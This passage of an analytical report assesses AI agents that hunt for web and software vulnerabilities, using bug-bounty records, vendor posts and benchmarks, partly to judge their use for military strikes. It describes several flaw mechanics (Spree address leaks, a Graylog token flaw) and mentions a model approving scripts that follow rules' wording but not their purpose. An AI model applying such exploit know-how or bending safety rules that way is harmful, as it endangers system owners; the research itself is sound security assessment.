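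One likely cause is ease of proof, since a validator can confirm that a script runs in a browser without the owner's help. Another may be XBOW's own choices, as it wrote that it concentrated on specific classes of flaw while it had few resources. If so, the mix of findings partly reflects where XBOW looked and doesn't show everything the agent could find.

Such reports also earn smaller rewards. HackerOne's rewards average about $635 per valid report for a cross-site scripting flaw and about $1,265 for an insecure direct object reference, which is harder to recognise.

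Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, reviewed the badges on XBOW's profile for CyberScoop. The badges covered data leaks, XML exposure, cross-site scripting, command injection and access control. Koran called the work "surface material" compared with in-depth campaigns, but command injection doesn't fit that description well, because it can let an attacker run commands on a server. HackerOne's annual report compares hackbots to traditional scanners that pick up surface-level flaws, while in the company's *Hacking in the Age of AI* Prins credits them with consistent results on remote code execution, XXE and SSRF as well. Both accounts could be true if the agents can find all of these but find cross-site scripting far more often.

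The mix of vulnerabilities matters a good deal in applying these results to military targets, because cross-site scripting alone does not get an attacker into the network behind the site.

### Points from unpaid programmes

XBOW says most of the 303 triaged reports went to disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but did not resolve it. Each of these reports still earned XBOW seven points.

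XBOW's 433 accepted reports were worth 433 × 7 = 3,031 points before any bounties. Triaged reports account for 303 × 7 = 2,121 of these, or 70%. The 209 informative reports did not lower its score. A hacker with 53 resolved reports, each with a bounty in the top tier, would earn nearly the same total, 53 × (7 + 50) = 3,021 points. This is only a rough estimate of the score that put XBOW first, because bounties would have added to its total and some of its points may date from before the quarter in question.

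Several people on Hacker News argued that flaws are easy to find in unpaid programmes. One, a co-founder of a company that makes tools for manual testing, said that simple flaws accumulate there because nobody can make a living from programmes that pay nothing. Another said that first place did not make XBOW the best bug hunter in the United States, but that a tool that finds easy flaws cheaply and with few false alarms would be valuable, because there are a great many that leading researchers don't want to spend time on.

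According to an anonymous commenter who read XBOW's profile, 22 of 24 closed reports to Walt Disney were valid, compared with 3 of 43 to AT&T. Others in the thread noted that Disney pays no bounties while AT&T pays up to $5,000, which suggests that paid hunters had already searched AT&T's systems. They also noted that AT&T's rules exclude much more, which could explain the gap even if the systems were equally hard to break. Figures for two programmes from an anonymous source aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show how much an overall acceptance rate depends on which programmes it includes.

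An unpaid report can still describe a serious flaw in an important system, so this criticism applies more to the ranking than to the agent's ability. It is indirectly relevant to military targets, because if XBOW did best where few skilled people had looked before, its results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against systems that a government has paid specialists to examine for years.

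### A funded company among individuals

Mayoral-Vilches takes the review of every report by XBOW's staff as proof that the agent needed people to filter out its mistakes, while XBOW attributes the review to HackerOne's policy. Under either explanation, the figures reflect the combined work of the agent, its validators and the staff. XBOW has not published how many findings its staff held back.

Another team's bug-hunting agent suggests how wide the gap between raw and submitted findings can be. PentesterLab (2026) reports that roughly 80% of the agent's raw findings were false, and that around 60% were still false after the team added a second agent to disprove the first one's claims. XBOW's validators were probably much better, given how few of its reports were closed as not applicable. But a final human review would also keep that number low, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

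HackerOne acted on the complaint about fairness. XBOW had investors, a research team and plenty of computing power, while most of its rivals on the leaderboard were individuals. "It's a company, it's not just one person," Prins told CyberScoop. In August 2025 HackerOne divided the boards between individuals and collectives, its term for companies and AI-powered groups. Prins presented the change as a way to show how contributors achieve their results, and said individual researchers were still finding most of the serious flaws that matter to a business.

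However, the new leaderboards do not separate people from AI. In HackerOne's survey of more than 1,820 researchers, 67% said they used AI or automation tools to speed up their work. Many of XBOW's human rivals in the spring of 2025 used AI assistants, so the ranking does not compare a machine with unaided humans.

In judging what a state could do, the cost of each success matters more than the fairness of the contest, because a state could outspend XBOW many times over. There is little evidence about that cost. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW earned less in bounties than it spent running the agent, which was "quite compute intensive and not cheap". He expected better data centres to bring the cost down.

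A rough upper limit on XBOW's bounty income supports this. If more than half of the triaged reports went to programmes that pay nothing, at most 281 of the 433 accepted reports could have earned a bounty. At HackerOne's average of $1,090 each, those would have brought in about $306,000, and XBOW probably earned a good deal less, since its reports were mainly in a class that pays below the average. The platform's top earner made $1,079,738 in a year. XBOW did not need the money. First place brought it publicity on the day it announced $75 million from investors, and gave it live targets on which to improve the agent.

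XBOW soon stopped competing on HackerOne. In the August post, Waisman said the company had achieved its main purpose there and would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release, using the platform for feedback and to try out experimental features. Any later fall in its ranking is therefore poor evidence that the agent had reached its limits. The 2025 figures are also old for this field. XBOW compiled them before it adopted GPT-5, which the company says more than doubled the agent's performance.

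### The missing failures

Despite these disputes, the record shows that an AI agent can find real flaws in live systems, which no laboratory test could establish. Within a few months, and without source code or inside knowledge, XBOW found several hundred flaws that the people responsible for those systems accepted as real. Some of the reports were rated critical. Even if we give as little weight as possible to easy types of flaw and unpaid programmes, a criminal or a state with a similar tool could expect to break into some websites.

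XBOW's success rate can't be calculated from the public record because the company has never published its failures. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW says its agent can scan thousands of applications at once. To take two hypothetical totals, the 433 accepted reports would amount to about one for every five sites if XBOW had attacked 2,000 sites, or one for every 231 if it had attacked 100,000. The published record doesn't rule out either total. The rate is also hard to calculate because one site can yield several reports and one flaw in a widely used product can affect many companies. XBOW found such a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that was exposed on more than 2,000 hosts.

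XBOW has not published a success rate, so nobody can use its record to estimate an attacker's chances against the particular systems that a disarming strike would have to reach. An attacker planning such a strike would also want to know how often defenders noticed the attempts. XBOW has not published that either, and it had little reason to count detections on a platform where owners invite attacks.

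## What platforms and programme owners report

Platforms and programme owners see every report they receive, including bad ones that a vendor might leave out. They don't see the attempts that found nothing, so they can't supply XBOW's missing success rate. But they can measure how much the number of reports has grown since 2025 and how much of that growth comes from valid reports.

### HackerOne's figures for 2026

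HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties between July 2025 and June 2026. The year before, it counted about 84,900 valid reports and paid out $81 million, so both totals grew by roughly a tenth.

Most of that growth came in 2026. Kara Sprague told Zorz (2026) in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier and grew faster still in the third quarter. If HackerOne paid the earlier $81 million evenly over the year, it paid about $51 million in the first half of 2026 ($40.5 million × 1.26). That leaves $38 million for the second half of 2025, slightly less than a year earlier.

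Submissions grew faster than payouts. HackerOne's technology chief, Rice (2026), reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received a record 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year before. The valid share held steady, and 32% of valid findings were rated high or critical, up from the usual 26–28%. Programme owners fixed only 19% more flaws than a year earlier. HackerOne's backlog of valid, unfixed reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62. An attacker with tools similar to those of the original finder could also find the flaws in that backlog.

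Rice attributes the growth to large numbers of human researchers who use AI to extend skills they already had, so the totals can't be credited to autonomous agents. HackerOne also reports a 222% rise over two years in valid "AI vulnerability reports", which are reports of flaws in AI products, such as leaked system prompts, whether a person or an AI found them.

### What the chief executive says AI misses

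Sprague told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale. She thinks it is less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as an approval step that someone can skip, or when several harmless behaviours together let an attacker take over an account. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties.

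HackerOne surveyed 408 researchers active on its platform in the summer of 2026. (A separate survey covered 111 security leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million.) The 72% measures what researchers believe about their own work. It fits Sprague's view that AI has taken over finding the simple flaws and left the harder ones to people. It would fit equally well if AI were helping people find business-logic flaws, and 85% of the researchers surveyed said they were building up their AI skills. The survey covered only active researchers, so it missed anyone whom AI had already driven out of bug hunting.

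HackerOne also has a stake in the answer, because it sells access to a crowd of human researchers. Sprague (July 2026) argued in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that hunters who all use the same few models will share the same blind spots. This argument is good for HackerOne's business, but it is plausible, and it implies that agents will often find the same flaws as one another. Sprague would not say how long the human advantage will last.

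### How much of the flood is valid

Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, has published more detail than most programme owners. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, its HackerOne programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together and at least four times the earlier rate. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so Elastic built an AI agent that does the first sorting for about $2 per report.

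The agent works through eight stages. It extracts the report's claim, then assesses whether the behaviour is a flaw or a feature, who could realistically exploit it, and what access that person would already have. Later stages score the severity and decide whether to try to reproduce the flaw. A second agent scores the report before it receives the first agent's analysis. If reproduction is worthwhile, the system follows the reporter's steps on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision.

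On 764 past reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. That is less impressive if most reports are invalid, because a system that rejected every report would also agree with the engineers most of the time. In a sample of 300 reports, people had rejected about a third of those the system would have accepted (68% precision).

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in *From Reviewers' Lens*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a test set drawn from 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which 86% were valid. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, which is worse than calling every report valid, and it recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. Elastic's agent had the advantage of rules based on the company's past decisions, for example that some Elastic products are meant to send requests to other servers.

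Elastic has not published the share of its 2026 reports that were valid, but its other figures give a rough range. Its agent rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage, so at most 30% are valid if those rejections are right. Elastic says that about 40% of the remaining reports go on to reproduction, which confirms roughly half of them, or 6% of the reports analysed (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5). Elsewhere in the post, it says that about 30% of all reports go to reproduction, which would make the confirmed share 15%. Some valid reports never need reproducing, so the true share is probably between 6% and 30%. As a share of everything submitted, it would be lower, because HackerOne's own AI screens out some reports before they reach Elastic's agent.

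### Owners who stopped paying

The longest public record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that manufacturers build into phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that by early July 2025 only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

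According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), within three months reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share describing confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, as high as before the slop began. Almost every report showed signs of AI. Later in the year Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day. At seven reports a week and 15% valid, curl would learn of a real vulnerability about once a week, compared with about once every ten weeks at the early-2025 rate of two reports a week and 5% valid.

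Careless reporters no longer had a reward to chase, and the models had improved at about the same time. The end of the bounty could explain why the slop disappeared but not why the number of real findings rose, which better models can explain. Programmes that still paid went on receiving junk. The platform Bugcrowd saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March 2026, most of them false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. In October Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

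Other bounties closed because AI was finding too many real flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012, spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. HackerOne paused the fund, saying that AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws and that the balance between finding and fixing them had to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a volunteer project whose software runs many web servers, had relied on that money. It still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them, according to its *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

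Every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years has been of low or medium severity, and the project last published a high-severity one in October 2023. In a batch of 45 AI findings that Stenberg reviewed, 11% were vulnerabilities and 80% were ordinary bugs. Anthropic's Mythos model first scanned curl in May 2026 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. AI still finds many flaws in curl after decades of review and testing by developers, but so far none that would help an attacker much.

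### Agents that followed XBOW

FireCompass, which sells automated security tests, ran its agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026, spending about $5,000 a month on cloud services and AI models. The company reports that the agent finished third on the US leaderboard for the second quarter. It captured that ranking on 17 July with the leaderboard filtered to web applications and to business accounts that had chosen the United States as their country. FireCompass also describes the result as reaching "the world's top three", which a ranking filtered this way doesn't support.

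FireCompass also claims first place among newcomers and second place, ahead of XBOW, for reputation from critical flaws. Both rankings cover the first 17 days of a quarter, in which FireCompass filed 37 reports. XBOW had announced almost a year earlier that it would stop competing.

FireCompass placed third with few accepted reports. Programme owners had accepted 19 of the 150 it filed in the second quarter. If all 19 had earned top-tier bounties, they would have been worth 19 × (7 + 50) = 1,083 points, about a third of what XBOW's accepted reports earned in 2025, not counting bounty points.

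Two independent hunters, Thacker and JD, got better results with fewer resources. *We built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) reports 126 findings in the first half of 2026, 88 of them rated high or critical. JD worked on it while employed full-time as a cardiologist. They call this development the "Bug Bounty Singularity", which Thacker had defined in an earlier newsletter as the point at which a hackbot earns more in bounties than it costs to run. Thacker guessed in that newsletter that the agents of the day could find perhaps 1% of the flaws in a hardened live application. Thacker now dates the change to December 2025, when a skilled hacker could start earning thousands of dollars by spending hundreds on AI models.

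| | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, April–June 2026 | Thacker and JD, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 41% | 13% | 61%, including some still under review |
| Duplicate | 20% | 39% | 28% |
| Informative or not applicable | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Undecided | 15% | 12% | Counted as accepted |
| Running cost | More than it earned in bounties | About $5,000 a month | Hundreds of dollars to earn thousands |
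| People | Company staff | One review shift a day | Two, part-time |

Thacker and JD count 112 of their findings, or 89%, as "confirmed real". That count includes findings still under review, so the confirmed share is lower.

The kinds of flaw have changed as well. Cross-site scripting made up 78% of valid hackbot reports in 2025. In FireCompass's second quarter, 6 of 150 reports were reflected cross-site scripting, while 35 concerned access control or insecure direct object references. Thacker and JD also found many of these. Only five of FireCompass's reports described business-logic flaws, consistent with Sprague's account. But FireCompass's counts are of submitted reports. It rated 65 of them high or critical, while owners had accepted only 19 reports of any severity.

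### What the agents cost

FireCompass's computing bill for the quarter would be about $15,000, or $789 per accepted report. If the 58 duplicates were also real flaws, as FireCompass argues, the cost would be $195 per real flaw. At HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, the 19 accepted reports would have covered the computing, but not the cost of the people who reviewed them or built the agent. XBOW never published its bill, so the size of the drop in cost is unknown, but by 2026 an agent clearly no longer needed a large investor.

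The agents still needed skilled people. In 2025 XBOW's staff sorted programme rules by hand and reviewed every report. FireCompass automated the sorting but kept the human review. Thacker and JD had each spent a year writing instructions for AI agents and using them to find real flaws. When they put the same instructions into an agent that ran by itself, its output was mostly noise. They realised that they had been steering the earlier agents by telling them to retry a request or look somewhere more promising.

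They took months to fix this, adding full logs, a loop that kept the agent working, and a supervising agent that abandoned poor targets. At one point, 80% of their spending on models went on trying to log in to websites that block automated visitors. After they moved the logins to an ordinary computer, the agent could reach the pages where access-control flaws are found, and the number of critical findings rose sharply. PentesterLab concludes that most of the work of building such an agent is on the systems around the model.

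People probably still had a lot of checking to do. About 60% of findings were still false after a second agent had checked them, so someone would have to review around 280 findings to get 112 real ones.

### Effort and skill in the counts

A contributor's total depends on its skill, but also on how many targets it tries, how long it keeps at each one, and how quickly people can check and file the results. FireCompass blames its many duplicates on having one review shift a day instead of three, which let other hunters file the same flaws while its reports waited. With more reviewers and the same agent, it would have ranked higher. Reputation may help too. Zheng and colleagues found that reviewers ruled more favourably for established reporters in borderline cases, even when the reports were nearly identical.

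PentesterLab describes a test in which effort mattered more than the quality of the model. Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on the source code of phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, which contained an unpublished flaw. One autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Leading commercial models found it only on some runs. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, because a simple program made it read the code file by file, using 120 million tokens. That would have been expensive on a paid service, but on a local machine it cost little more than the electricity.

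Almost anyone with some expertise can now search this patiently for vulnerabilities, including criminals and small states. Defenders can too, and they have the source code and can search it before an attacker does. Tools that two people can build in their spare time don't give any state the lead over its opponent that it would need for a disarming strike.

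## Controlled tests of which flaws agents find and miss

In a controlled test, researchers choose the targets. If they also know which flaws the targets contain, they can count the flaws an agent misses, which bounty records leave out.

### The Docker Hub campaign

XBOW ran an early large test on programs from Docker Hub. Dolan-Gavitt told the Black Hat audience that the company started with about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely each was to hold a realistic web application. The ranking used download counts, user stars, the date of the last update and the size of the image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run). XBOW then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense against it.

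Before the tests, XBOW changed the applications' default passwords, because agents otherwise "solved" many targets by logging in as the administrator. It also closed network ports that an application didn't need, since the models were good at exploiting services left open by accident. The agents received the application's source code from the image, which helped them find more flaws.

The company then planted canaries and attacked each image 100 times for each group of flaws. The groups were file reading and remote code execution, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and, if the application used a database, SQL injection. Repetition can make a weak agent productive, and an agent with one try at each target would have found much less. If a single attempt had a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw, and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)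 of finding it.

By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 flaws to the software's developers.

| Class of flaw | Share | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 46.0% | 80 |
| Path traversal | 10.3% | 18 |
| Open redirect | 9.2% | 16 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8.0% | 14 |
| XML external entities | 6.9% | 12 |
| Remote code execution | 6.3% | 11 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.7% | 10 |
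| Other file reading | 3.4% | 6 |
| Server-side template injection | 1.1% | 2 |
| SQL injection | 0.6% | 1 |

(The counts are calculated from the percentages and add up to 170, which leaves four reports in classes that Dolan-Gavitt's chart does not name. In template injection, the server runs an attacker's input as part of a page template.)

These shares depend heavily on what XBOW looked for and could prove. It did not search for access-control or business-logic flaws in this campaign, so the list doesn't show whether the agents could have found them. Path traversal and XML flaws are easy to prove with a canary, because one secret file on the server works for both. XBOW had fewer chances to find SQL injection, which it tried only on applications with a database.

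The list also leaves out most of what the agents found. About 650 more issues had yet to be reported, because finding the maintainers was the hardest step to automate. If XBOW reported some classes of flaw sooner than others, the full mix could look quite different.

Even so, the results are more varied than those on HackerOne. Cross-site scripting of both kinds made up 52% of the Docker Hub reports, compared with 78% of valid hackbot reports on HackerOne. With source code and canaries available, agents proved many more flaws that affect the server itself (64 of the 174, by the count above). An agent found that Apache Druid, a database program, built internal web addresses by joining pieces of text, one of which the user supplied. The agent changed that piece to make Druid fetch a canary from a server that outsiders could not reach.

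Nobody knows how many flaws the images contained, so the campaign gives no miss rate.

### Why some classes are easier

Agents do best on flaws that are easy to test for and confirm. Casey Ellis told CyberScoop that this is because language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback. An attempt at cross-site scripting, for example, gives immediate feedback because the script either runs or doesn't. The agent can adjust its input and try again, and the validator can use the same result as proof of the flaw.

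Difficulty also varies within a class of flaw. *AWE* (2026) describes a web-testing agent that ran on three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, against a practice application with deliberate flaws. All three solved every reflected cross-site scripting task. Stored cross-site scripting was harder when the application had a content security policy, which tells browsers which scripts they may run. Claude and GPT-4o solved 67% of those tasks and Gemini solved 50%. These models are now old, but the results show that a count of "cross-site scripting flaws" is a poor measure of an agent's skill.

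Flaws that are easy to confirm can still be serious. Most of the publicly disclosed flaws in XBOW's *Advisories* with identifiers from 2025 or earlier are in web applications. Of the 27 with identifiers from 2026, 13 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), seven are in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, and one is in the mail server Exim. Almost all of these 21 are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Such errors often crash the program or set off a checking tool, so the feedback is about as clear as a pop-up box. Several of the Linux flaws let an ordinary user of a machine gain higher privileges. The list doesn't include a success rate, but it shows that XBOW's agents are no longer confined to websites.

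HackerOne's Michiel Prins gave CyberScoop a different explanation from Ellis's for why agents miss loopholes in workflows. He said that to find one, an AI has to understand what the application is for and the business around it. Researchers can test the two explanations by giving agents a reliable way to confirm logic flaws. The agents should then find these flaws if confirmation is the main obstacle, but keep missing them if the main obstacle is understanding.

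### Access-control flaws with a clear test

XBOW's staff made a reliable check by hand for Redmine, a project-management program. They planted canaries, which are secret strings, where the agent's account had no right to read, and Dolan-Gavitt reports that the agent found a way around the authorisation rules. This supports Ellis, but the staff had done part of the work by deciding which data to treat as off-limits. A canary also would not reveal that a shop had paid a refund twice, because that flaw exposes no secret string.

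In XBOW's tests of Spree Commerce, open-source software for online shops, the agent created more of the evidence itself. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) describes how the agent found two previously unknown insecure direct object references.

To find one of these flaws, the agent logged in as a customer and noticed that the page for editing a postal address had a number in its URL. When it tried other numbers, the server refused the requests. The agent then discarded its login cookies and sent the request again as an anonymous visitor, and the server returned another customer's name and address.

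The other flaw required some preparation. The agent created a guest's shopping cart and attached an address to it, then created a second cart under a customer's account. It asked Spree to use the guest's address for the customer's cart, identifying the address only by its number. Spree did so and included the full address in its reply. The address in effect served as a canary, because the agent had supplied it and could recognise it in the reply.

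Spree's developers fixed both flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-22588* (2026), the US government's record of the shopping-cart flaw, classifies it as an authorisation bypass through a user-controlled value. An agent built by GitHub Security Lab found another flaw in how Spree checks who owns an address, and the lab's staff verified it by hand. Spree compared the account that owned the address with the one that owned the order. Guests have no account, so both values were empty and Spree treated them as a match.

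Agents can therefore find some access-control flaws without hand-planted canaries. But Spree broke an obvious rule, since no shop wants strangers to read its customers' home addresses. Many applications have rules that an outsider could not guess.

### Logic flaws with a hidden check

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Ellis's explanation against Prins's. Its benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 real flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers call all of these business-logic flaws, but use the term broadly enough to include many access-control flaws.

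One example is a flaw in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Ordinary users may create access tokens, which work like passwords for software, for their own accounts. Graylog checked whether a user had permission to create tokens but not whose account the new token was for. A user could therefore request one for an administrator's account and act with the administrator's powers. The request and Graylog's reply both look normal, and the only thing wrong is that the token belongs to someone other than the user who requested it.

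For each flaw, Yang and colleagues wrote a hidden check that detects the forbidden result, such as a token issued for somebody else's account. They confirmed that a known exploit triggered the check on the vulnerable version but not on the fixed one. An agent succeeded if it produced the forbidden result, even if it could not prove that it had. Each agent attempted each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

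| Model | Black-box | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

All six models missed 69 of the 132 flaws in both settings. A reliable check was not enough to find them, which favours Prins's explanation. Success rates within the benchmark also fit that explanation. They were 11.7 percentage points higher for access-control flaws than for the rest, and 11.9 points lower for flaws in workflows.

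Yang and colleagues also sorted the 1,353 failed attempts by cause. The most common cause, at 35%, was that the agent never worked out who should be barred from doing what. It accounted for 59% of failures by Opus 4.8, the best model. In Gitea, a program for hosting source code, someone with read-only access could obtain a release that its owner had not yet published. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but missed this one because it never identified the release as unpublished.

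Another 24% of failures came from badly run tests. When testing for AnonVul's flaw in Spree, GLM 5.2 found the relevant code but kept requesting order numbers it had made up. It never created a guest order to test with, whereas XBOW's agent had created its own carts. In 14% of failures, the agent misjudged its results. MiniMax M2.5, for example, took a success code from the server as proof of access even though the page read "401 Unauthorized". Agents had trouble confirming flaws in these tests, but less than they had understanding the rules.

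More time helped only a little. Yang and colleagues took ten of the unsolved flaws, raised the limits to an hour and $50, and added two stronger models. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, covering three of the flaws. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so repeating the short attempts might have worked about as well. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest model in the experiment went untested. A state using its own model would not face those safeguards.

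These rates also understate what an attacker could achieve, because the checks counted only the intended flaw. GPT-5.4 received no credit for finding four other defects in Gitea, although any of them might have been enough for an intruder.

AnonVul is so named because Yang and colleagues removed product names, version numbers and similar clues, so that models could not simply recall a published flaw. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. For a file-sharing program called Copyparty, it rose from two attempts in 12 to all 12. A familiar name can help a model recall how a program's interface works, and sometimes its past flaws. It can also mislead the model. Given Gitea's name, Kimi K2.6 spent its whole attempt on old flaws unrelated to the one it was supposed to find. On balance the names helped, and an agent facing specialised software that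 few outsiders have seen would not have that help.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) is more optimistic about logic flaws. It argues that agents are suited to finding them because agents can form and test hypotheses about a particular application, which people otherwise do by hand. Its agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with an exploit run on a local copy. But some of these flaws were exploitable only in a test environment. In another case, an agent raised a false alarm by reporting that one user could reach another's data, when the business's rules gave both of them access. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty, though in their tests it led agents to miss flaws. The two sets of results are compatible, since an agent that misses most of the logic flaws in each application can still find a large number across many applications.

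### Puzzles and real software

Agents do far better on artificial targets. XBOW has published a set of 104 small web applications, each with a deliberate flaw and a hidden flag, and many developers use it to compare agents. The set drew attention through XBOW's own early comparison, in which its agent took 28 minutes and a human tester took 40 hours. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose software solves nearly all of the challenges.

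Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran OpenAI's coding assistant Codex on the full set of 104 challenges twice with each of three models. Codex is not designed for security testing, and they gave it no special instructions. It solved an average of 67.3% of the challenges with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, the median challenge took 54 seconds and a full run cost about $70.

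Two purpose-built pentesting agents that used the same or nearly the same models as Codex had published scores 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points higher than Codex's. The newer models raised Codex's score by 25 points without any change to its design. Instructions written for security testing lowered its score.

With GPT-5.5, Codex solved every challenge that involved command injection or insecure direct object references, and 86% of those labelled business logic. The business-logic figure is far higher than in AnonVul, where the best model found 23%, but only seven of the 104 challenges carry that label, and they are much easier than real software. The agent is told at the start that a flaw exists and that a flag will confirm it, and a small application has few rules to learn. The challenges have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Dhakal and colleagues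 planted new flags so that models could not repeat memorized ones, but they could not rule out that the models had already seen the challenges themselves.

Even on these puzzles, a failed challenge with GPT-5.5 cost $3.47 on average, compared with $0.44 for a solved one, because the agent kept trying. Against targets where most attempts fail, an attacker would spend nearly all their money on failures.

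*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses rebuilt versions of 25 real open-source systems, containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. It sets three tasks for each flaw. In "Detect", the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is. Its exploit must either work on the current version and fail once the researchers fix one of the known flaws, or visibly disrupt the system. In "Exploit", the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to take advantage of it. In "Patch", it has to repair the flaw without breaking anything else.

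| Task | Best result, with up to three attempts | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12.5% | Codex with o3-high |
| Exploit | 67.5% | Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Patch | 90% | Codex with o3-high or o4-mini |

The agents were much better at exploiting a flaw than at finding it. Telling them which class of flaw to look for also helped. In an earlier version of the study with five agents, Zhang and colleagues found that this hint raised the bounty value of the flaws the agents detected from $5,855 to $10,275. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding where to look.

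All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The ten agents on Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page are of the same generation. The page shows near-perfect averages for them, but it has results for only 28% of the possible agent-task combinations, so those averages are not comparable with the original study's. Scores on XBOW's challenges rose quickly, so current agents would probably score far above 12.5% at detection.

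### Source code and live access

Testers can give an agent the source code, a running copy of the application, or both. XBOW compared these conditions when Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). XBOW used versions of open-source applications with known flaws and allowed each model 80 actions to produce a working exploit.

Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. How much this raises the success rate depends on the share of flaws Opus missed. If Opus missed half, a 42% reduction would raise the success rate from 50% to 71%. If it missed a tenth, the rate would rise from 90% to about 94%.

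XBOW then removed one kind of access at a time. Losing the live site hurt performance more than losing the source code, even though every flaw in the set could be found from the code alone. Without the live site, other models' performance fell even more than Mythos Preview's. A running application gives the agent the feedback that Ellis described. It also shows how configuration and outside components behave together, which matters because pieces of code that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tests of live sites, but it is hard to see how an agent could perfect an exploit without ever running it.

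Source code still helps an agent that already has a live target. In AnonVul, it raised the average success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. GPT-5.4 more than doubled its score with the code, while Kimi K2.6 gained only two points. Agents found 22 of AnonVul's flaws only with the code and five only without it.

Anyone can have both kinds of access to open-source software by installing a copy. For closed software, an attacker might have only the compiled program and would have to work out what it does (reverse engineering). Ziegler counts reverse engineering among Mythos Preview's most striking strengths and reports that the model coped with unusual firmware and embedded systems. If so, keeping source code secret protects a system less than it used to, provided the attacker can obtain the program.

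Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often a better use of the same money.

Mythos Preview also had poorer judgement about side effects. XBOW asked several models whether particular scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5, for which XBOW had tuned the instructions. Mythos Preview tended to approve scripts that followed the wording of the rules but not their purpose.

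### Two commercial agents on the same targets

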